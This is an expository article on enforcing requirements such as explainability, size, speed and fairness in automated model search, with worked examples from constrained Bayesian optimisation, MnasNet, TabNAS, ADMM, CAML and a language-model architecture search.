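# Enforcing explainability and other requirements in automated model search

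## The search, the requirement and the measure

Automated model search is software that proposes many candidate models, trains them on data, compares their scores and returns the best. Researchers usually call it automated machine learning, or AutoML. A bank might use it to predict which borrowers will repay, and a hospital might use it to predict which patients will come back within a month. Most such systems select models only for accuracy. Moosbauer (2023), in *Towards explainable automated machine learning*, warns that they may therefore choose an opaque model when a readable one would have been almost as accurate.

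The people who use a model, or are responsible for it, often want more than accuracy. They may want it to fit on a phone, treat two groups alike, or work in a way a person can explain. A requirement is a property of this kind stated in ordinary words. Search software cannot act on ordinary words, so someone must first turn the requirement into a number, and much can go wrong in the translation.

### The parts of a search

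Every search has a search space, the set of all candidates it is allowed to propose. In a small example from Moosbauer, the software fills gaps in the data with either the mean or the median. It either leaves the columns alone or compresses them by principal component analysis, which replaces them with a few weighted mixtures. Then it fits either a linear model or a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Some choices depend on others, such as the number of mixtures, which matters only if the software compresses the columns. A candidate is one complete set of choices.

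The search also needs a rule for proposing candidates. Grid search tries every point on a fixed grid, and random search draws points at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that takes little compute to the scores so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next candidate. It needs fewer trials than the other two methods, which matters because each trial requires at least one full training run, and no formula gives the score in advance.

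Training then fits the candidate to data, and a validation score records its error on examples that training did not use. The final choice is the candidate with the lowest error. In symbols, the search looks for

$$\lambda^* \in \arg\min_{\lambda \in \tilde{\Lambda}} c(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is one set of choices, $\tilde{\Lambda}$ is the search space and $c(\lambda)$ is the estimated error on new data. To get $c(\lambda)$, the software splits the data, trains on one part, measures the error on the other, and usually averages over several splits.

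The winning model's validation score overstates its performance, since the search picked the model partly for that score. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, therefore advise setting aside a held-out test set before the search begins and using it only to assess the final choice. They also warn about less obvious data leaks, such as filling in missing values with averages computed over the whole dataset, including the test set.

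The most common form of search is hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, whereas parameters are found during training. Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the number of layers in a neural network, their types and the connections between them.

A newer form of search uses a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent a single file containing a simple regression model. In each round, the agent edited the code to try a new idea, ran one evaluation of accuracy and one of readability, checked whether the scores had improved and saved the result. A running table of every model's name, idea and scores served as its memory. Runs typically lasted 50 to 200 rounds. The search space was any working model the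 agent could write in that file, rather than a preset list of settings, though the prompt ruled out merely adjusting a known model's hyperparameters.

### What needs explaining, and to whom

Moosbauer separates three things that people may want explained: the final model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the search system that configured the algorithm. At a bank, a loan officer wants to know why the model turned down a particular applicant. A data scientist wants to know whether tree depth or the number of trees did more for accuracy. A researcher who builds search systems wants to know why one system beats another across many datasets. In *Position*, Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) expand the scheme to four levels, so the numbering differs between the two works. From here on, enforcing explainability concerns the final model, as in the loan officer's question.

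Even for the final model, Moosbauer finds no agreed definition of explainability and no agreed way to measure it. A workable definition has to name the audience. Explainability is the degree to which that audience can learn, from a model or its explanation, how the model behaves and why. The definition also has to state the purpose, because a loan officer has to justify single decisions, while a modeller looking for errors cares more about average behaviour and an auditor may need both. If the model is a list of 200 rules of which exactly one applies to each applicant, the officer can look up the rule and read it out. An auditor who wants to know what the list does as a whole has a much harder task.

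One part of explainability, simulatability, can be tested directly. It is how well a reader can work out a model's outputs from its description. Singh and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model that prints as y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01. A reader asked for the prediction when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0 should answer 5.97. The reader in their example, a language model, passed three questions about the equation but failed the fourth, which asked for the input that would produce a given output. This failure matters because "what would I have to change to get the loan?" is the same kind of question.

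Domain experts are one source of such requirements. According to Lindauer and colleagues, they are typically very interested in understanding the final model or the general relationships in the data that it captures. Scientists often fit a model specifically to learn these relationships. Some evidence suggests that a lack of explanation deters users. Lindauer and colleagues cite interviews by Xin and colleagues (2021) with participants who built models by hand for higher-stakes projects because the automated tools were hard to interpret.

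Regulators are the other source. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses under the European Union's AI law. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that creditworthiness assessment belongs to Annex III, so a lender should plan for December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A lender who later reruns the search and swaps in a different kind of model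 would have to check whether that counts as a significant change.

### Readable models and later explanations

The lender can give the loan officer something to read in two ways. It can use a model that is readable in itself, such as a short decision tree or a linear scorecard with a few entries. Or it can use an opaque model, such as a random forest that combines hundreds of trees, and apply a separate method afterwards to explain what the model does. Moosbauer takes this distinction from Molnar (2022), who calls the first approach intrinsic and the second post-hoc.

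An explanation produced after a model is built can be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, and it can be low even when the explanation is clear. For example, a partial dependence plot, a popular method, varies one input and plots the model's average output. Suppose a longer repayment period raises the predicted risk for self-employed applicants and lowers it by the same amount for an equal number of salaried ones. The two effects cancel, so the plot is flat. A loan officer who trusts it will wrongly tell both groups that the repayment period made no difference.

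Moosbauer reports that Rudin (2019) argues strongly for readable models because explanations added later are often unfaithful to what the original model computes, or leave out too much detail. The objection is that allowing only readable models shrinks the search space and may reduce accuracy. Moosbauer also reports a comparison by Freitas (2019), which used repeated runs of the search system Auto-WEKA to compare the best readable model with the best opaque one. The readable model was often less than 1% less accurate. That favours Rudin's side, though the gap may be large on some datasets. The comparison also judged readability by type of model, so a decision tree with 400 leaves would count as readable despite being too large to read.

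### From requirement to threshold

"The model is explainable" can compress four separate things into one claim. The loan example pulls them apart.

The lender's requirement is that a loan officer can tell a refused applicant which facts led to the refusal and what change would have led to approval.

The measure is a number computed as a stand-in for the requirement. One option is the number of input features the model uses. Another is the share of questions about the model's decisions that loan officers answer correctly after reading a description of the model. The second is much closer to the requirement but also much more expensive.

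The estimate is the value of the measure calculated from finite data. Karl and colleagues point out that some criteria are deterministic, such as the memory a model takes up on disk, while others are noisy, such as its error on new data. Counting the features of a finished model involves no noise, but measuring the officers' success rate does. Suppose officers answer 45 of 50 questions correctly. The estimate is 90%, but if the questions are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%.

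The threshold is the value a candidate must reach to be acceptable. If the lender sets it at 85%, the estimate of 90% meets it, though the true rate may well be below 85%. The data can't determine the threshold, because someone has to decide that it is acceptable for officers to be wrong about roughly one question in seven, and that is a judgement about what applicants are owed.

A threshold on a measure gives the search a constraint. The problem becomes

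$$\min_{\lambda \in \tilde{\Lambda}} c(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{m}(\lambda) \geq \tau$$

where $\hat{m}(\lambda)$ is the estimate of the measure and $\tau$ is the threshold. The requirement itself appears nowhere in the formula. Karl and colleagues leave it to the practitioner to translate a real-world problem into objectives and constraints, and to decide which of the two a given requirement should become. A lender with no natural cut-off in mind can instead charge violations as a penalty in the objective, or ask for a Pareto front, the set of candidates that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

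### Does the measure track the requirement?

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the property it stands for. An IQ test has it to the extent that scores reflect intelligence rather than, say, practice at IQ tests. In the loan example, a model with five features looks simple by feature count, but if principal component analysis produced two of them by mixing thirty columns, the officer can't tell an applicant to improve them. Moosbauer argues more generally that elaborate feature engineering can make the whole system harder to interpret even when the final model is simple.

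How would anyone find out? Moosbauer describes three levels of evaluation from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), which differ in how much of the real situation they keep:

- **Application level.** The end users try the explanation in the actual product. Loan officers would handle real files with the model's explanation in front of them, and someone would check what they tell applicants.
- **Human level.** People without special expertise do a simplified version of the task. Volunteers might read a scorecard and predict its verdict on invented applicants.
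- **Function level.** No people take part. A formula, such as a count of features or rules, stands in for understanding.

The levels depend on each other. A feature count can be trusted to some degree if officers do better with models that have fewer features. Without that evidence, a low count shows only that the model has few features. Success with volunteers also needs checking, because they have no applicant in front of them and no knowledge of lending to help or mislead them.

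The language-model tests of Singh and colleagues are hard to place in the scheme because their category depends on the intended reader. Their stated audience is AI agents that analyze data, so a language model answering questions about a printed equation is close to the intended reader doing a simplified task. If the intended reader were a loan officer, the same test would be a function-level stand-in, because no person takes part.

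The level of evaluation a search can use depends on how much time and money it takes. Each run by Singh and colleagues produced between 42 and 103 working models. If ten loan officers spent half an hour on every candidate, a search over a hundred candidates would take 500 hours of their time, and the lender would have to pay again for the next search. So the measure inside the loop is nearly always a formula or an automated test, and people see only the winning model at the end, if they see it at all. By then the search has been selecting for good scores throughout its run, which can make a measure stop tracking its purpose, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Even if feature count matched how well officers understood a lender's old, hand-built models, it may not do so for a model the search selected for its low count.

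## Four ways to enforce a requirement during a search

Once the lender has a measure and a threshold, the search software can use them in four ways. It can leave violating candidates out of the search space (restriction), propose them and then discard them (rejection), or keep them but lower their scores (penalty). It can also treat the measure as a second objective and return the whole range of trade-offs for a person to choose from (Pareto search). Real systems often combine these methods.

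A lot depends on when the requirement can be measured. *AutoML in Heavily Constrained Applications* (Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan, 2023) separates known constraints, which software can check before it trains a candidate, from unknown constraints, which it can check only afterwards. A limit on the number of features is a known constraint if each candidate lists its features in advance. A limit on the number of leaves in a decision tree is usually an unknown constraint, because training determines how far the tree grows. A requirement on the share of questions that loan officers answer correctly is also an unknown constraint.

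### Restricting the search space

Restriction replaces the search space $\tilde{\Lambda}$ with a smaller set:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \tilde{\Lambda}_R} c(\lambda), \qquad \tilde{\Lambda}_R = \{\lambda \in \tilde{\Lambda} : \text{the settings } \lambda \text{ guarantee the limit}\}$$

The lender could allow only decision trees with yes-or-no splits and a depth of at most four. Such a tree has at most 16 leaves, and each decision depends on at most four tests, so an officer never has to cite more than four facts. The lender could also remove principal component analysis from the search options, so that every input stays a column an applicant would recognise.

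This only works if someone knows before the search which settings guarantee compliance. If so, any search algorithm works unchanged and wastes no training runs on models that violate the requirement. Sometimes it is unacceptable to learn by trial which settings comply. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) mentions a chemist who knows that certain mixtures of reagents explode and doesn't want to run experiments to find the boundary between safe and explosive mixtures.

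Restriction often excludes too much. A depth limit of four rules out a tree of depth six with only nine leaves, which officers might find easier to read than a full tree of depth four with 16. The search also never trains models outside the restricted space, so nobody learns how much the restriction reduced accuracy.

It can also exclude too little. Neutatz and colleagues cite a finding by Schelter and colleagues that filling in missing values with the mean introduces bias, and conclude that a search with a fairness constraint should drop that option. Dropping it probably helps, but a model can treat groups unequally for many other reasons, so the software still has to measure the trained model's fairness.

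### Rejecting violating candidates

Rejection does not change the search space but adds a check to the search loop. For a known constraint, the check is an "if" statement that runs before training, so rejecting a candidate takes almost no compute. For an unknown constraint, the software must fully train each candidate before it can reject it. If a fraction $p$ of the proposals comply and the software draws them independently, it trains $1/p$ candidates on average for each compliant one, or 50 when $p = 0.02$.

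Some measures let the search reject a candidate before training it on all the data. CAML, a system built by Neutatz and colleagues, trains each candidate first on ten examples per class, then on twice as many, and so on. Training time and model size normally grow with the amount of data, so CAML can drop a candidate as soon as it exceeds a limit on either.

Any model that rejection returns meets the requirement, at least according to the computed measure. But the search may find no such model, or use most of its budget on models that violate the requirement. Discarding these violators also gives the search no information about where they are. With Bayesian optimisation, one might try to fix this by recording a very large error for every violator, so that the statistical model steers the search away from them.

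Gelbart and colleagues found that that shortcut works badly. In one experiment they tuned a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a limit of one million weights. The software could compute the number of weights before training, but it couldn't predict whether training would diverge, meaning that the weights would reach useless values. The baseline recorded 90% error for every violation, the same as random guessing among ten digits. Their statistical model was a Gaussian process, which predicts similar results for similar settings, so it fitted these artificial jumps in error poorly. The search that modelled the constraints separately did better.

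Their other comparison, on a topic model, is closer to explainability. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, each with its own probabilities over words. Topics are easier to interpret when they concentrate on few words, so Gelbart and colleagues required the average entropy of the topics to stay below $\log_2 200$ bits, the entropy of a topic spread evenly over 200 words. Modelling the constraint separately again worked clearly better. The experiment did not test whether readers could tell what a topic was about.

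### Predicting which candidates will comply

The method that beat the shortcut is constrained Bayesian optimisation. It starts from expected improvement, a common rule for choosing the next candidate. Let $t$ be the lowest expected error among the settings that the statistical model already considers compliant with high confidence. If a new candidate $x$ turns out to have error $y$, the improvement is $\max(0, t - y)$. The model predicts $y$ as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average improvement is

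$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, t-y)] = \sigma\,\big(z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\phi$ is its density. The value is high when the predicted error is low, and also when the prediction is very uncertain.

A candidate that breaks a constraint can't be the answer, so it brings no improvement however accurate it is. The quantity to average is therefore $\max(0, t-y)$ if all $K$ constraints hold and zero otherwise. Gelbart and colleagues assume that the uncertainties about the error and about each constraint are independent, in which case the average of the product is the product of the averages:

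$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(C_k(x)\big)$$

where $C_k(x)$ means that $x$ satisfies constraint $k$. To get each probability, they rewrite the constraint as $g_k(x) \geq 0$ and fit another Gaussian process to the observed values of $g_k$. If that process predicts mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the probability is $\Phi(\mu_k/\sigma_k)$. For a limit $\tau_{\max}$ on running time $\tau$, for example, they use $g = \log \tau_{\max} - \log \tau$.

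Suppose the lender's best compliant model has an expected error of 0.15. One candidate has a predicted error of 0.12 and another 0.14, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their expected improvements are about 0.031 and 0.014, so an ordinary search would train the first. If the first has a 30% chance of complying and the second 90%, multiplying each expected improvement by the chance of complying gives about 0.009 and 0.013, so the constrained search trains the second.

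At the start, the model may predict no compliant candidates, in which case $t$ doesn't exist. The method then ignores the error and picks the candidate with the highest probability of meeting all the constraints. The search either finds a compliant region this way or moves on as the probability near the failed candidates falls.

The independence assumption is convenient but can be wrong. If candidates that are more accurate than predicted also tend to be bigger than predicted, the product overestimates how promising they are. The user also has to choose the minimum predicted probability that a constraint holds. This choice matters most when the measure is noisy, as the officers' answers would be.

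The separate models also help when one measurement takes much more time or money than another. Gelbart and colleagues give the example of a food company that wants a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of tasters like. The company can calculate the calories, but it needs people to judge the taste. Similarly, the lender might measure validation error in minutes but need days for a session with loan officers. Gelbart and colleagues' method picks a candidate with the formula above, then picks the measurement that should most reduce uncertainty about the best compliant candidate relative to the time or money required. It makes the two choices separately because a search that judged each measurement by the improvement it would bring on its own would get stuck. In an unexplored region, neither measurement alone can establish an improvement, because that requires both a low error and confidence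 that the candidate complies.

### Charging for violations

A penalty adds the measure to the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \tilde{\Lambda}} \; c(\lambda) + w\, m(\lambda)$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is something to keep small, such as the number of features, and $w$ is its price in units of error. The software needs $m(\lambda)$ for every candidate it scores, so an unknown measure has to wait for training. The attraction is that the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one that any search algorithm can handle. But somebody has to set $w$, and a lender who knows that ten features is the most an officer can work with may have no idea how much error one feature is worth.

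There may also be no right value. Suppose the search has found three models:

| Model | Error | Features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 20 |
| B | 0.15 | 10 |
| C | 0.18 | 3 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, since moving from any one to another improves one column and worsens the other. For B to beat A, we need $0.15 + 10w < 0.10 + 20w$, which means $w > 0.005$. For B to beat C, we need $0.15 + 10w < 0.18 + 3w$, which means $w < 0.0043$. No weight satisfies both, so as $w$ rises, the winner changes directly from A to C at about 0.0047. The limit "at most 10 features" removes A, and B then wins because its error is lower than C's.

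On a plot of error against features, B lies just above the straight line from A to C, which passes through an error of about 0.147 at ten features. A weighted sum can only select points where the lower edge of the cloud of points bulges towards the origin, so no choice of weights selects B. A lender who runs the search with fifty different weights could therefore conclude that no good ten-feature model exists.

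Penalizing only the excess avoids the problem here. With $c(\lambda) + w \max(0, m(\lambda) - 10)$, models B and C have no penalty and A has a penalty for ten surplus features, so the search selects B whenever $w$ exceeds 0.005. But this version needs a threshold as well as a weight, and if the weight is too low, the search still selects a model that exceeds the threshold.

### MnasNet's soft and hard rewards

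An influential early penalty concerned speed. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, searched for image-recognition networks that run quickly on a phone. Earlier searches had counted arithmetic operations as a stand-in for speed, and the count misled them. Two existing networks, MobileNet and NASNet, need 575 and 564 million operations per image but take 113 and 183 milliseconds. So the search ran every sampled network on a real phone and used the reward

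$$R = \mathrm{ACC} \times \left[\frac{\mathrm{LAT}}{T}\right]^{w}, \qquad w = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \mathrm{LAT} \leq T\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is the measured time per image and $T$ is the target time.

In the hard version, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = -1$. A network that meets the target time gets a score equal to its accuracy, and a network that takes twice the target time gets half its accuracy. In the soft version, both exponents are −0.07, so at equal accuracy a faster network scores slightly higher, whether or not it meets the target. The value −0.07 comes from an observation that doubling the time usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. If the slower, more accurate network should score the same as the faster one, then $1.05 \times 2^{\beta} = 1$, which gives $\beta \approx -0.07$.

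Tan and colleagues used the soft version with a target of 75 milliseconds. The three networks they picked from the search all missed the target, with accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 76.7% at 78, 84 and 103 milliseconds. With those final accuracies, all three have a soft reward of almost exactly 0.750, so a network 37% over the target scores about the same as one 4% over. They intended this, because each search took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips and they wanted several good trade-offs from a single run.

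The hard version doesn't strictly enforce the limit either. Under it, the 78-millisecond network would score 0.723, higher than the 0.720 for MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network that takes exactly 75 milliseconds and has an accuracy of 72.0%. Anyone who needs a strict limit has to reject the networks that exceed it at the end of the search, whatever the reward was.

### When a penalty hides the best candidate

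*TabNAS* (Yang, Bender and colleagues at Google, 2022) reports a different failure, in which the penalty steers the search away from the best compliant candidate before the search has properly tried it. The paper demonstrates this on a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Each hidden layer can have two, three or four units, and the limit is 25 parameters. The best network within the limit has four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second, which makes exactly 25 parameters, including biases.

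The search used a controller, a program that keeps a separate set of probabilities for each layer and raises the probability of choices that earn a high reward. All sizes are equally likely at the start, and a first layer of four units fits the limit only with a second layer of two, so it breaks the limit two times out of three. The penalty therefore lowers the probability of choosing four units in the first layer before the controller is likely to have found the one good combination. A strong penalty led the controller to a compliant but worse network, and a weaker one led it to a network that broke the limit.

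TabNAS rejects violators before training and makes no update for them. On its own this would skew the updates. The usual rule, REINFORCE, changes the probabilities in the direction of the gradient of $(Q(y) - \bar{Q}) \log P(y)$, where $Q(y)$ is the quality of the sampled network $y$, $\bar{Q}$ is a running average of past quality and $P(y)$ is the probability of sampling $y$. The rule is sound if $y$ comes from $P$. After rejection, $y$ comes from $P$ restricted to the set $V$ of compliant networks, in which its probability is $P(y)/P(V)$. Averaged over those samples, the gradient of $\log P(y)$ equals the gradient of $\log P(V)$ instead of zero. Whenever quality runs above its past average, the controller would therefore also drift towards sizes that comply often, however good or bad they are. Yang and colleagues correct for this with

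$$J(y) = \big(Q(y) - \bar{Q}\big)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(V)}$$

where the first factor counts as a constant when taking the gradient. For a small search space, the software computes $P(V)$ exactly. For a large one, it draws random networks from the controller and estimates $P(V)$ from them, which is cheap because counting parameters needs no training.

In the toy example, the corrected controller found the best network. On Criteo, an advertising dataset, it also reached a lower validation loss than random search or the penalised reward. The case for rejection is strongest when, as in these tests, the software can check the limit before training, compliance depends on several choices together, and the search adjusts those choices separately. Limits on readability can easily meet the same conditions. A lender might accept many features in a linear scorecard but only a few in a deep tree, and a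 penalty could then steer the search away from deep trees before it had tried one with few features.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

When a constraint is unknown, the software can't reject candidates before training them, and a fixed penalty weight is a guess. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2019), in *An ADMM Based Framework for AutoML Pipeline Configuration*, instead adjust the penalty during the search. They use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard optimisation problem into easier parts and solves them in turn. Their framework treats each constraint as a black box, so the software needs only the constraint's value for a given candidate, not its formula.

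Ram, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Constrained CASH Problems with ADMM*, explain how the constraints enter. Let $z$ be the choice of algorithms, $\theta$ their hyperparameters, $f$ the error, and $g_m(z,\theta) \leq \varepsilon_m$ the constraints. For each constraint they add a slack variable $u_m$ between 0 and $\varepsilon_m$, which stands for the unused part of the allowance and turns the inequality into the equation $g_m = \varepsilon_m - u_m$. The search then minimises

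$$f(z,\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{m}\Big[g_m(z,\theta) - \varepsilon_m + u_m + \frac{\mu_m}{\rho}\Big]^2$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed constant and $\mu_m$ is a price that changes from round to round. Each round has four steps:

1. Hold the algorithms fixed and tune their hyperparameters and the slack variables, for instance by Bayesian optimisation. This step treats whole-number settings as if they could take any value, with a further term that keeps them near allowed values.
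2. Round those settings to the nearest allowed whole numbers.
3. Hold the hyperparameters fixed and choose the algorithms again.
4. Update each price by $\mu_m \leftarrow \mu_m + \rho\,(g_m - \varepsilon_m + u_m)$.

Suppose the limit is 10 and a candidate scores 14, with $\rho = 1$ and a multiplier that starts at zero. The excess of 4 adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4^2 = 8$ to the objective. The multiplier then rises to 4, and in the next round the same excess adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(4+4)^2 = 32$. The penalty keeps growing as long as the violation persists, and nobody has to guess the right weight beforehand.

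Splitting the search also makes each part small. One search space that Ram and colleagues used had nearly 100 hyperparameters, but fewer than 15 mattered at a time once the algorithms were fixed. On an artificial test problem without extra constraints, the split search reached the joint search's best result 120 times faster.

They tested the constrained version on loan data from Home Credit, a consumer lender, with limits on prediction time and on unequal treatment of age groups. They also ran the same search without the limits and then discarded the models that broke them. The constrained search found a larger share of compliant models, and its best compliant model was more accurate. The gap closed as the limits loosened, as expected, since a loose limit excludes few of the models an unconstrained search would find. A lender with strict requirements therefore loses the most by searching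 for accuracy first and filtering later.

Like a penalty, ADMM can let individual candidates violate the limits throughout the search. The usual proofs that it converges apply to convex problems, in which every local optimum is global, but a search over learning algorithms is not convex. So the software has to check compliance again before it returns a model.

### Searching for the whole Pareto front

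Pareto search postpones the threshold. If we want to minimise $k$ measures $f_1, \ldots, f_k$, candidate $y$ dominates candidate $x$ when

$$f_i(y) \leq f_i(x) \text{ for all } i \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(y) < f_j(x) \text{ for some } j$$

The front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the example above, it contains A, B and C. A model with an error of 0.16 and 12 features would not be on the front, because B has a lower error and uses fewer features.

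*Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization for Automated Machine Learning* (Gardner, Golovidov and colleagues, 2019) describes Autotune, a search system from the software company SAS that works this way. Autotune spreads an initial set of candidates evenly over the search space and evaluates them. It then evolves new candidates by combining and randomly altering existing ones. At the same time, it takes small steps in each direction from selected members of the current front, and halves the step size wherever no step finds another front member. EAGGA, an evolutionary search whose objectives include accuracy, the number of features and the number of feature interactions, also returns a front.

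The measures must be available for every candidate the search compares, but the lender can wait until the end to set the limit, when it can see how much error the limit would add. Moving from A to B halves the number of features and adds five percentage points of error, while moving on to C removes seven more features and adds three points. No single score contains that information. Gardner and colleagues illustrate this with two invented classifiers, which could be fraud detectors, tested on 10,000 cases of which 1,000 are positive. One catches 900 and raises 500 false alarms, and the other catches 350 and raises 100. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a standard summary score, is 0.73 for the first and 0.49 for the second, yet a card company that finds false alarms very costly might prefer to start from the second.

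This approach uses a lot of computing on models nobody wants. Gardner and colleagues note that if the two objectives are the false positive rate and the false negative rate, the front can include a model that always answers "no" and another that always answers "yes". The problem gets worse with more objectives, because a candidate only has to be hard to beat on one of them to stay on the front. Choosing late is also risky, because a lender who sees the accuracy figures before deciding how much explanation it owes applicants may well decide that it owes them less.

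Autotune can combine the front with constraints. If a candidate violates a constraint by more than a small tolerance, any candidate with a smaller violation dominates it, regardless of their errors. The search therefore moves towards compliance first and then explores trade-offs inside the permitted region. A lender might require at most 15 features and ask for the front within that limit. The search would then keep B and C and would not refine models like A.

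### Adapting the search to the constraints

CAML also puts compliance first, but as a single score to maximise:

$$-\sum_{i}\Delta c_i \;+\; \Big[\sum_i \Delta c_i = 0\Big]\cdot \mathrm{BA}$$

Here $\Delta c_i$ is the distance by which a candidate misses constraint $i$, the square bracket equals 1 if the candidate meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, and BA is balanced accuracy, the share of each class's cases that the model gets right, averaged across classes. A candidate that violates a constraint has a negative score, so it can never beat a compliant one. Near misses score higher than large ones, which guides the search toward compliance. The score jumps at the boundary, as in the shortcut that failed for Gelbart and colleagues, but CAML uses a different statistical model that separates good settings from bad ones by rank, so the size of the jump matters much less.

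CAML's more original feature is restricting its own search space to suit the declared constraints. The full space has 302 hyperparameters, far too many to explore in five minutes. Beforehand, the system runs searches on many datasets with different constraints and different subsets of the space. It then trains a random forest on the results to predict whether a search configuration will beat the default. When a user supplies a dataset and constraints, CAML uses the forest to pick a configuration from a prepared pool of 11,911. For a five-minute search with no other constraints, CAML kept 55 of the 302 hyperparameters on average.

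Neutatz and colleagues compared this adapted search with the same system searching the full space, giving each five minutes. Under the strictest limit they report on prediction time, 0.79 milliseconds, the adapted search averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.42 and the full search 0.25. Under the loosest, 3.02 milliseconds, the averages were 0.74 and 0.64. The benefit was smaller for limits on model size. Both searches averaged 0.25 under a limit of 4,026 bytes, and under 32,266 bytes the adapted search averaged 0.63 and the full search 0.59. Spearmint, which uses the constrained Bayesian optimisation of Gelbart and colleagues, also searched the full space and never averaged above 0.06 under the prediction-time limits, presumably because most of its runs found no compliant model. Multiplying by the probability of compliance may be a sensible rule, but it can't make up for having only five minutes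 to search a space of that size.

The preparation took two weeks of trial searches and two more weeks to build the pool. That is worthwhile for a provider that serves many users with similar kinds of limits, but hardly for a lender that builds one model a year. The tests covered limits on size, training time, prediction time and fairness, but not explainability. Neutatz and colleagues do mention a cap on the number of features as a known constraint that would make a model easier to interpret.

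A search with a strict limit also needs a minimum accuracy, so that it can report failure instead of returning a useless model that meets the limit. In one fairness test, the limit required perfect equal opportunity, meaning that the model correctly gives the favourable answer equally often to members of each group. A rival system, Auto-Sklearn2, scored 0.50 and CAML scored 0.10. Auto-Sklearn2 got its score by using dummy classifiers, which treat both groups identically but are useless because they give everyone the same answer. Neutatz and colleagues had deliberately excluded such models from CAML. A feature limit has the same loophole, since a model that refuses every applicant uses no features and is easy to explain.

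### A ceiling in the prompt

When a language model writes the candidates as code, the person running the search can state the limit in the prompt, but the model may ignore it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) present AgentNAS, in which a language model designs a neural network and divides it into slots, each with several interchangeable parts. A conventional evolutionary search then looks for the best combination of parts. For the runs with a size limit, they stated a maximum number of parameters in the prompts and also rejected every larger candidate before training.

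They capped network size at that of the networks an older method, GAEA DARTS, had found. They tested this on the three tasks where AgentNAS had exceeded that size the most: sorting photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100), finding traces of cosmic rays in telescope images (Cosmic) and classifying satellite measurements over time (Satellite). The error for Cosmic is the chance that the model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one (one minus the area under the ROC curve). Lower is better throughout.

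| Task | GAEA DARTS | AgentNAS with ceiling | AgentNAS without ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.02% (4.9M parameters) | 18.10% (4.1M) | 15.50% (26.0M) |
| Cosmic | 0.229 (0.4M) | 0.014 (0.29M) | 0.051 (11.2M) |
| Satellite | 12.51% (3.4M) | 9.35% (3.3M) | 10.85% (54.7M) |

On CIFAR-100, the result was 2.6 percentage points worse under the ceiling. On Cosmic and Satellite, the constrained search found better networks that were less than a tenth of the size. Every network allowed under the ceiling was also allowed without it, so the ceiling can only have helped by steering a search with a finite budget toward better networks. Jeong and colleagues observe that under the ceiling the networks relied less on size and more on processing suited to the task, such as taking a logarithm of the input for Cosmic.

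Chance may also have contributed. The unconstrained figures come from one run per task, and on another task in the same work, ten runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of almost four percentage points. The 1.5-point gain on Satellite could easily be luck, but the gain on Cosmic, where the error fell by nearly three quarters, is less likely to be. The constrained runs used the prompt and the check together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. However, only the check guarantees that the final network is small enough.

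The guarantee covers only the number of parameters. On Cosmic, the constrained network had about 3% as many parameters as the unconstrained one but needed more arithmetic operations, 10.17 billion against 8.43 billion. No loan officer could read a network with 290,000 parameters, so a lender using this method would need an upper limit on something much closer to what the officer has to understand.

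## Counting features, interactions and rules

The easiest way to measure explainability is to have software count parts of the finished model, such as its rules or input features. This requires no human readers, so a search can do it for thousands of candidates. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, these counts are function-level measures.

### Why sizes don't compare

The usual measure is size, which for a linear model means the number of non-zero coefficients, for a decision tree the number of leaves or the depth, and for a rule list the number of rules. In symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, it is usually the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula. Size is a sensible guide within one family of models, since a scorecard with five entries is easier to check than one with fifty. But many of these measures allow comparisons only within a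 family, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) point out in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, and a search often has to choose between families.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least three of five conditions. As a scorecard, the policy has five coefficients of one point each and a threshold of three. A decision tree tests the conditions one at a time and stops at the third pass or the third failure. This can happen in 20 ways, so the tree needs 20 leaves to make the same decisions. A limit of ten parts would allow the scorecard but not the tree. Yet to explain one refusal, an officer reads only one path of three to five tests, which is hardly more work than adding up the scorecard.
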